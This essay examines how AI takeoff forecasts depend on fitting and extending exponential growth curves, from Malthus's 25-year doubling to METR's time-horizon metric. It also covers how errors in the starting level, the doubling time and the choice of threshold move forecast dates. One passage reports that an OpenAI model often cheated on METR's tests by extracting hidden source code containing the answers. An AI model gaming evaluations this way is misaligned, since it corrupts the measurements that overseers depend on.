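# Exponential Growth Curves in Forecasts of Technological Takeoff, and How Much They Depend on the Starting Point

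## Exponential curves, Malthus and the idea of takeoff

Technology forecasters often collect past values of some quantity, such as the number of components on a chip, fit a growth curve to them, and extrapolate by extending the curve until it reaches a level that interests them. Much of the argument that very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is near now relies on extrapolation. The method was used earlier in the study of population, where a similar dispute arose two centuries ago. The forecast date depends heavily on the starting point, meaning both the level from which the forecaster extends the curve and the earlier pace with which they compare a later one.

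The most common curve is the exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal period, and it then doubles at regular intervals. The formula is

y = y0·e^(rt)

where y0 is the starting level, t the time elapsed since then, r the growth rate and e a constant of about 2.718. To find the doubling time T, set y equal to 2·y0. The starting level cancels, which leaves e^(rT) = 2 and therefore

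T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

A growth rate of 0.0277 a year, or roughly 2.8 percent growth from one year to the next, gives a doubling time of 25 years. The doubling time does not depend on the starting value, y0, so we cannot work out how large the quantity is from the doubling time alone.

A quantity that doubles every period looks very different on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. Suppose it starts at 1. On the linear axis below, each unit takes up 1 millimetre, and on the logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up 10 millimetres.

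| Period | Value | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 mm | 0 mm |
| 2 | 4 | 4 mm | 20 mm |
| 4 | 16 | 16 mm | 40 mm |
| 6 | 64 | 64 mm | 60 mm |
| 8 | 256 | 256 mm | 80 mm |

On the linear axis the first four periods lie almost flat along the bottom, and the last two take up three quarters of the height. On the logarithmic axis the points form a straight line, because taking logarithms of the formula gives ln y = ln y0 + rt. The growth rate r is the slope of this line, and the starting level y0 determines where it begins.

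### Malthus and the 25-year doubling

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, made the best-known early argument from an exponential curve in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that population grows geometrically when nothing checks it, while food can at best grow arithmetically. Geometric growth is the older term for exponential growth counted in steps, and arithmetic growth adds the same fixed amount in each step. If both start at one unit and each step is 25 years, population grows 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 while food grows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. After two centuries, population is 256 and food is 9.

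Malthus argued that want, disease and postponed marriage would keep any country's population from following the first series for long. Textbooks nevertheless call the plain exponential the Malthusian growth model, because it describes his unchecked case, in which the yearly increase is always proportional to the current population.

Malthus's numbers depend on his assumption that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years. He took the figure from the United States, where, he wrote, food was more plentiful and the checks to early marriage fewer than in any modern state of Europe. He wanted a population growing with as little hindrance as possible, so he chose the fastest-growing country he knew. He still thought the figure cautious, "short of the utmost power of population", and later editions set it beside quicker rates. The mathematician Leonhard Euler had calculated a doubling in 12.8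 years for a population in which one person in 36 dies each year and births outnumber deaths three to one. His calculation is correct, since a net gain of two in 36 is 5.6 percent a year. So although a 25-year doubling was extreme for a country, it was the slowest rate Malthus considered for unchecked growth.

William Godwin, the political philosopher whose hopes for human improvement the *Essay* had set out to refute, challenged Malthus's evidence in *Of Population* (1820). He reduced Malthus's proof to one sentence, the claim that the population of the northern states had doubled "for above a century and a half successively, in less than twenty-five years", and the assurance that this growth came "from procreation only". He then looked up the sources. One was a 1761 sermon by Ezra Styles, a New England minister, who gave doubling times of 25 years for Rhode Island as a whole and 20 or 15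 for places inland. Another was Richard Price, a writer on annuities and population, but Price referred his readers to Styles, and Godwin doubted that he counted as a separate source.

In October 1818 Godwin wrote to ask Malthus for his source. Malthus replied the next day, naming Price and Styles and adding that newer figures more than confirmed them. The American censuses of 1790 and 1810, he said, showed the population growing at a rate that would double it in about 23 years, and an estimate for 1749 implied a doubling time about the same or shorter. This, he wrote, "would admit ample allowance for foreign immigration."

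The letter does not calculate how ample its allowance for immigration is, but the calculation is easy. Doubling in 23 years requires growth of 3.01 percent a year, and doubling in 25 years requires 2.77 percent. The difference is 8 percent of the total rate, so if immigrants and their descendants accounted for more than about a twelfth of the growth rate, births among the settled population could not have doubled it in 25 years. Had they accounted for a quarter, doubling from births alone would have taken close to 31 years. The letter gives no count of arrivals, and its figures go back only to 1749, some way short of a century and a half.

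Godwin objected to the American figure mainly because of immigration, and he spent a large part of his book on the history of emigration across the Atlantic. He used Sweden as his own baseline and inferred that a population would take a little more than a hundred years to double, even under favourable conditions. Price had described a doubling in 84 years, which falls between the American and Swedish rates, as very slow compared with that of the colonies.

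If population grows at Price's slower rate and Malthus's food series stays the same, then after two centuries population is 5.2 times its starting level and food is 9 times, so there is still more food per head than at the start. Population overtakes food only after about 317 years, whereas if it doubles every 25 years it pulls ahead right after the first 25. Malthus's general conclusion still holds, since any exponential eventually passes any straight line, but the crossover comes almost three centuries later.

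Malthus could fairly reply that European growth rates already include the effect of the checks, so they cannot show how fast population would grow without them. The dispute is therefore about what the curve describes as well as the quality of the data. An unchecked rate from a thinly settled continent was a reasonable basis for a claim about human fertility, provided that immigrants were excluded from the count, but it was a poor guide to how population would actually grow.

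### Two other curves

Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, or logistic curve. It begins almost exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling on the standard logistic curve. The usual example is a new product spreading through a fixed number of households, where early sales lead to more sales until few households remain without the product. Well below the inflection point, an S-curve and an exponential are nearly the same, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data.

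Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. It is hyperbolic when the doubling time shortens so regularly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes eight years, the second four, the third two and so on, any number of doublings fits within sixteen years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic fit implies that the trend must change before that date. Hyperbolic curves appear in models where a larger population produces more technology and better technology supports a larger population.

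### Takeoff as a change of pace

In writing about AI, a takeoff is a period in which AI capability or economic output grows much faster than before. The word covers two changes that can happen at different speeds. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI itself improves, as it approaches and passes human level, from how fast its impact on the world increases.

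In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 percent. An economy growing at 3 percent a year needs more than 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would require faster world growth than any in living memory.

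His test uses a four-to-one ratio between the old doubling time and the new one, so it can be extended to other periods, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. The research group found two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period up to four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, less certain, ran from 10,000 to 4000 BC and coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The evidence is thin because the estimates came from a Wikipedia table, the early records are sparse, and, according to a note on the page, the underlying spreadsheet contains an error.

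In the same exercise, the late Middle Ages would count as the start of a fast takeoff if measured from 1300, because output doubled in the following three centuries and there was no doubling in the preceding 1,200 years. AI Impacts left the case out because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and the 1,200 years ending in 1200 do contain a doubling. The later growth is the same in both comparisons, so the classification depends on the baseline period.

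Other definitions of takeoff also depend on the starting point. One common yardstick for transformative AI is a tenfold rise in the growth rate of the world economy. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, it must reach 20 percent, which doubles the economy in 3.8 years, while if it starts at 4 percent, it must reach 40 percent, which doubles the economy in 2.1 years. Bostrom's categories specify only lengths of time, but applying them requires deciding when the transition began. The natural sign of that is a change from the earlier pace of progress, so these categories depend on a baseline too.

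### Two measures of AI capability

Economic output responds late to new technology, so most current forecasts use measures of what AI systems can do. The most prominent is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI system then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the predicted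 chance is 50 percent.

A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. It also doesn't sharply separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original task suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

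*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a factor of 1,440, or ten and a half doublings. On a linear chart twelve centimetres high, GPT-3.5 would sit less than a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, so METR's chart uses a logarithmic axis. METR (2026) has put the error bars on individual points at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

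The tasks also change. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and in November it published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The same article gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, but the original paper reported seven months and said the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

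The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, but a combined index can track progress across several generations of tests. Unlike the time horizon, an ECI score has no natural zero, so doubling a score has no meaning. Progress is instead measured in points per year, and a steady pace is a straight line on a linear axis.

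A speed-up on such an index is therefore the later slope divided by the earlier one. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI research inside Anthropic. Using the company's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). If the earlier rate had been a fifth higher, the same recent progress would have given a speed-up of about 1.6.

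## How a starting level, a growth rate and a threshold give a date

A doubling time alone gives no date. The forecaster also needs a level to start from and a threshold, meaning the level whose arrival they want to date. Suppose the quantity stands at X0 on the date t0 and doubles every D days. By a later date t it has gone through (t − t0)/D doublings, so

X(t) = X0·2^((t − t0)/D).

This is the same curve as y0·e^(rt), with ln 2 / D in place of the growth rate r. Call the threshold X* and its arrival date T. Setting X(T) equal to X* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

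T = t0 + D·log2(X*/X0).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting level and the threshold. A quantity that starts at 5 and doubles every 100 days reaches 40 after three doublings, or 300 days after t0, because 40/5 = 8 and log2 8 = 3.

The date t0 has to match the starting level. METR plots each model's time horizon against the day the developer announced the model, but it can publish the result well after that. A forecaster who takes the level from METR's chart but counts from the day METR published it will get an arrival date that is too late by the length of the delay.

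### How errors carry through to the date

Suppose the true starting level is half of X0. The number of doublings needed to reach the threshold X* becomes log2(2X*/X0) = log2(X*/X0) + 1, so the threshold arrives one doubling time, D, later. The delay is the same whether the threshold is one year away or thirty. In general, if the starting level is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by D·log2 k.

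METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the time-horizon paper, uses this property to defend its forecast. METR argues that if its absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival time would change by only about two years. The formula gives 23 months, because a factor of ten is 3.32 doublings (log2 10) and each doubling takes seven months. But METR is confident only that the trend is between one and four doublings a year. A tenfold error would shift the date by ten months at four doublings a year and by more than three years at one.

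Doubling the threshold also delays the date by one doubling time. The formula uses the threshold and starting level only as a ratio, so a mistake that doubles both doesn't change the date.

An error in the doubling time recurs in every remaining doubling, so if D is wrong by ΔD, the date moves by ΔD·log2(X*/X0). For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. The two ends of that interval give dates 162 days apart after three doublings and 540 days apart after ten. The starting level therefore tends to matter more than the growth rate for a nearby threshold, and less for a distant one. If the starting level is off by a factor of two and the doubling time by 20 percent, the two errors move the date equally when the threshold is five doublings away.

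The errors can also reinforce each other, because the newest models influence both the starting level and the slope. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell. The trend became steeper, with the doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 to 131 days. For a forecast that starts from GPT-5, the revision moves the predicted date of a one-month horizon 296 days earlier. The higher starting level accounts for 105 of those days and the shorter doubling time for the other 191.

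This calculation assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted partly to models with horizons in that easier range may therefore be too short for longer tasks. If the doubling time changes along the curve, as it does in hyperbolic growth, a wrong starting level can also do more than shift the date by a fixed amount.

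### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.38 doublings. METR's doubling time is 88.6 days when fitted to models since 2024, 130.8 days since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. At those rates, growing from 16 hours to a working month would take about 300, 440 and 665 days respectively.

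The table repeats the calculation from both ends of METR's interval, and for a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Starting level | Threshold | Doublings | Days if D = 88.6 | Days if D = 130.8 | Days if D = 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | Month (167 hours) | 4.30 | 381 | 562 | 844 |
| 16 hours | Month (167 hours) | 3.38 | 300 | 443 | 665 |
| 55 hours | Month (167 hours) | 1.60 | 142 | 210 | 315 |
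| 8.5 hours | Year (2,000 hours) | 7.88 | 698 | 1,030 | 1,548 |
| 16 hours | Year (2,000 hours) | 6.97 | 617 | 911 | 1,369 |
| 55 hours | Year (2,000 hours) | 5.18 | 459 | 678 | 1,019 |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used here, and "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound.

Raising the starting level from 8.5 to 55 hours brings the dates for the one-month and one-year thresholds closer by the same amount, 239 days with the shortest doubling time and 529 days with the longest. Changing the doubling time moves the one-year date more than the one-month date. From a starting level of 16 hours, going from the shortest doubling time to the longest delays the one-month date by 365 days and the one-year date by 752.

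A starting level can be far less certain than this interval suggests. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. A working month is 3.9 doublings above 11.3 hours, which would take between 344 and 763 days at the doubling times in the table. If the time horizon is 270 hours, the model has already passed a working month. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

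Smaller choices in measurement also affect the forecast date. METR (2026) found in March that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. That drop is three quarters of a doubling, which moves the date by 65 to 145 days. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change a measurement of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Those two values are 1.3 doublings apart, so one task could move the date by four to nine months.

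A forecast can reduce this noise by starting from the fitted trend line instead of the latest model, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* does. The paper treats the slope as more reliable than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together, with less effect on the slope. The choice of starting point changes the date. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 6.5 doublings, which at the paper's doubling time of 207 days gives December 2028. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029, partly because o3 was above the long-run trend, so a forecast from the line starts lower.

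### How forecasters choose the threshold

The paper gives two reasons for choosing a month. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people on tasks they have a month to do would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees finish settling in and begin to produce value, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as they do. These are reasons to care about AI at around this level, but not to choose 167 hours over 80 or 400. AI would reach 80 hours about one doubling earlier, and 400 hours about one and a quarter doublings later.

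The required success rate is part of the threshold. The paper forecasts when an AI will succeed at month-long tasks 50 percent of the time. In the paper's measurements, horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, a difference of 2 to 2.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, requiring 80 percent success makes the forecast date 14 to 18 months later. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, later wrote for METR that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, and that measuring horizons at 99 percent would require far larger and better benchmarks.

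The date also depends on whose month of work the forecaster means. METR's testers start each task with little prior knowledge of the code involved. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for long projects, a month of a maintainer's work would take contractors 835 to 3,000 hours, and the forecast date would be 16 to 29 months later at a seven-month doubling time. The ratio is probably smaller for long projects, because learning the code takes up less of the total time.

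The choice of units alone can change a forecast by a year. Lee and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers, both extend a trend of about seven months per doubling, and both write when the leading model has a 12-hour horizon. Lee expects week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. The guide puts them in 2028 and 2029, and year-long tasks in 2031. Lee defines a week as 40 hours of work and a month as four such weeks, and starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the formula gives his years. The guide doesn't define its units. If they are calendar units, with 168 hours in a week, 730 in a month and 8,760 in a year, the same starting level gives spring 2028, mid-2029 and the second half of 2031, which match the guide's years. Working hours would also give those years if the guide started from the trend line, which passes below the 12-hour model.

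A larger disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines as AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The piece objects that many readers took METR's forecast to mean AGI within five years, when the forecast concerned software tasks, and rather tidy ones. METR scored its tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16, counting features such as a changing environment. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR did find that AI performance improved at similar rates on its messier and tidier tasks, which supports extending the trend somewhat beyond tidy work but has little bearing on tasks messier than any in the set.

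*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, connects the two more readily. It interprets the data as tenfold growth a year, a doubling time of 110 days, and treats this pace as suggesting a median of about three years to AGI. The longest horizon in that update, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, would take about 18 months at that pace to reach METR's 167 hours. After three years it would be roughly 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half working years. The commentary expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, so the horizon it associates with AGI is presumably shorter than that, but three years still allows for a threshold well beyond a working month.

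Other critics think the starting level is too high for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can complete there. If the horizon on such work were 30 times shorter than on METR's tasks, reaching the threshold would take another 4.9 doublings, a delay of 14 to 32 months at the doubling times in the table. The delay would keep growing if progress on real work were also slower. The essay claims that it is, because at 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This part of the argument is weaker than the claim about the current level because it estimates a growth rate from only four months at one company.

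Thresholds beyond a month are harder to define. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or without any. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so he thinks there is no right answer. The guide for policymakers suggests that an AI with a one-year horizon might be able to solve any problem in its field that people can, because even very complex problems might split into pieces that each take a person a year. If so, raising the threshold from one year to ten would add 3.3 doublings to the forecast without describing a more capable system.

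Some forecasters instead define the threshold by what the AI can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over all the coding work at a company developing advanced AI. This is closer to what people want to know, but forecasting it from METR's data also requires assuming what time horizon such a system would have. If one forecaster assumes a working month and another assumes ten working years, their thresholds are almost seven doublings apart. Those doublings would take 20 months at the shortest doubling time in the table and more than three and a half years at the longest. The group's model also lets each doubling take more or less time than the last, and Kwa notes that this parameter alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

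## What is measured, and how the graph is drawn

All these dates come from extrapolating a single measure, the time horizon. The same models fall on a different curve when capability is measured another way, and that curve may not be exponential.

The ECI, for example, has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI measurements cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A constant number of points a year gives a straight line. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam also titled *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that among the models METR tested, every five extra ECI points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. By this rule, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days.

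| Years elapsed | ECI points gained | Time horizon, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 28 | 49 |
| 3 | 42 | 338 |

Both columns describe the same progress, but on different scales. Epoch AI gives each model a capability score (ECI) and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts the model's result on the benchmark from the difference between the two. METR does much the same, using the difference between the logarithm of a model's time horizon and the logarithm of a task's length. An ECI score therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, so when time horizons grow exponentially, ECI scores rise roughly in a straight line.

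The same trick works on any series that keeps rising. If y = f(t) and f always increases, applying the inverse of f to every measurement gives f⁻¹(y) = t, a straight line. Exponentiating the result gives eᵗ, an exponential curve. Neither step changes the models' ranking, so a test that can only rank models cannot show whether progress is exponential.

Ordinary benchmark scores can hide progress as they near their ceiling. Lee reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent. Measured from 93 percent, the shortfall fell from 6.6 points to 2.8, so the newer model eliminated more than half of the avoidable mistakes, although the raw scores look like a plateau.

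A third scale is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tracking it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On Lee's figures, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period, a factor of 90. Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and TheZvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to the later stages.

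### The case for human working time

Besides ranking models, a good unit should have ratios that mean something outside the test, and it should still work when the existing questions become too easy. Human working time meets both requirements fairly well. Lee notes that GPT-2 could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds and GPT-5 could complete tasks that took them about three hours, so one scale covers a 5,400-fold range that no single exam could. An hour of work also has a price, which an employer can compare with the cost of running the model.

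Nobody has shown that equal steps on the scale have equal consequences, for example that doubling from five minutes to ten matters as much as doubling from five days to ten. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which suggests that equal steps aren't equally hard for the models either.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into METR's tasks but argued that the time an expert needs is a flawed measure of a problem's difficulty. A task that takes people longer is not always harder for a computer. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes and a calculator no noticeable time, while people recognise a friend instantly, which computers could not do for decades. METR's unit works only to the extent that, among the kind of tasks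 it uses, those that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is true on average in METR's suite, and the logistic fit depends on it.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. The method includes computing costs and partial improvements, which a pass-or-fail test leaves out, but METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and a single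 contest is weak evidence about other research.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* divides them into 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. In one of the longer software tasks, the programmer must match payments that arrive in different currencies and time zones without counting any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

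Because METR averages the human times with a geometric mean, one very slow worker has a limited effect. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, this mean is the cube root of 16, or about two and a half hours, against an ordinary average of 3.7. One can write the logistic curve that METR fits to the AI's attempts as

P = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

where P is the chance of success, L the task's length in human time, H the time horizon and b the steepness of the curve. When L equals H, the chance is one half.

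Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is H divided by 4^(1/b). With b = 1, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. That is about the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent and, according to Naam, 4 hours at 80 percent. A flatter curve widens the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, no better than older models.

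If the slope b stays the same from one model to the next, the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same rate, and switching between them changes the forecast date but not the doubling time. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. If newer models had flatter curves, the 80 percent horizon would grow more slowly than the 50 percent horizon.

The formula also gives a horizon for 99 percent success, which is H divided by 99^(1/b). If the 50 percent horizon is four times as long as the 80 percent horizon, it is 99 times as long as the 99 percent horizon. If it is six times as long, the ratio rises to about 380. A 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would therefore correspond to a 99 percent horizon of roughly two and a half to ten minutes. METR does not publish such figures, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

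### Objections to the tasks and the human times

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's result in May 2026. He argued that a 50 percent success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of software tasks doesn't measure general intelligence. METR agrees with much of this. It warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. On reliability, it replies that the trend at higher success rates is probably similar, since the 50 and 80 percent trends are alike. This is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection, because the horizon at those rates could be a hundred times shorter than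 at 50 percent.

Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and nothing in the environment changes unless the AI changes it. In METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result does not describe current performance. METR found that models improved at similar rates on both halves, which supports the slope of its trend line. METR also concedes that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of a program scoring it.

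He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He matched 35 of the suite's 46 HCAST task families to risk ratings that the tasks' creators had published. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers would raise the horizon of any model that had learned them, but they would steepen the trend only if newer models had learned more of them. When METR removed the public tasks in a test in March, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. That is consistent with memorisation, but the remaining tasks may have been harder.

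The objection Witkin considers most serious concerns the people METR timed. The suite used 286 successful human attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, by engineers whom METR's staff had recruited mostly through their own contacts. METR paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, but it also paid bonuses that rewarded success and speed. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate for each hour of the task's average time, and the fastest also received the full rate for each of those hours. At $100 an hour, on a task that averaged four hours, an engineer would earn $900 for finishing first in three hours and $700 for finishing behind someone else in five. An engineer who didn't expect to be the fastest could therefore still earn more by taking longer.

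ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

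Suppose METR records a time L for a task whose true human time is c·L^a. The factor c changes every horizon by the same proportion, so the doubling time D stays the same. The exponent a changes the doubling time to D/a. An error therefore affects the growth rate only if its proportional size changes with task length. ErnestScribbler names one such error that METR's public data cannot rule out. Stronger engineers may have taken the harder tasks, in which case the recorded times for long tasks are too short, a is greater than 1, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports. If hourly pay slowed people down more on long tasks, horizons have been growing more slowly than METR reports.

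### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's suite wears out when a model solves most of the long tasks, whereas a conventional benchmark wears out when scores crowd together near the top. The logistic curve needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves to locate the point of 50 percent success, so without enough failures, nothing limits the estimate from above. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. Marcus adds that the same tasks still have plenty of room to measure the point of 80 percent success, and that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the broader ECI.

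Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 for one person and $24,000 for three. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. When METR enlarged the suite in January, it found that it also had to define more carefully which kinds of tasks the number should represent.

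A program cannot score some of the open-ended work that Kinniment and colleagues added in the update of 20 November 2026. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

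These ratings only rank the designs. They don't measure how many times better a borderline design is than a clearly inadequate one, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Progress on these tasks may also be slower, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best in areas like coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Those areas are also the easiest to benchmark, so a trend measured there may overstate progress elsewhere.

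### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

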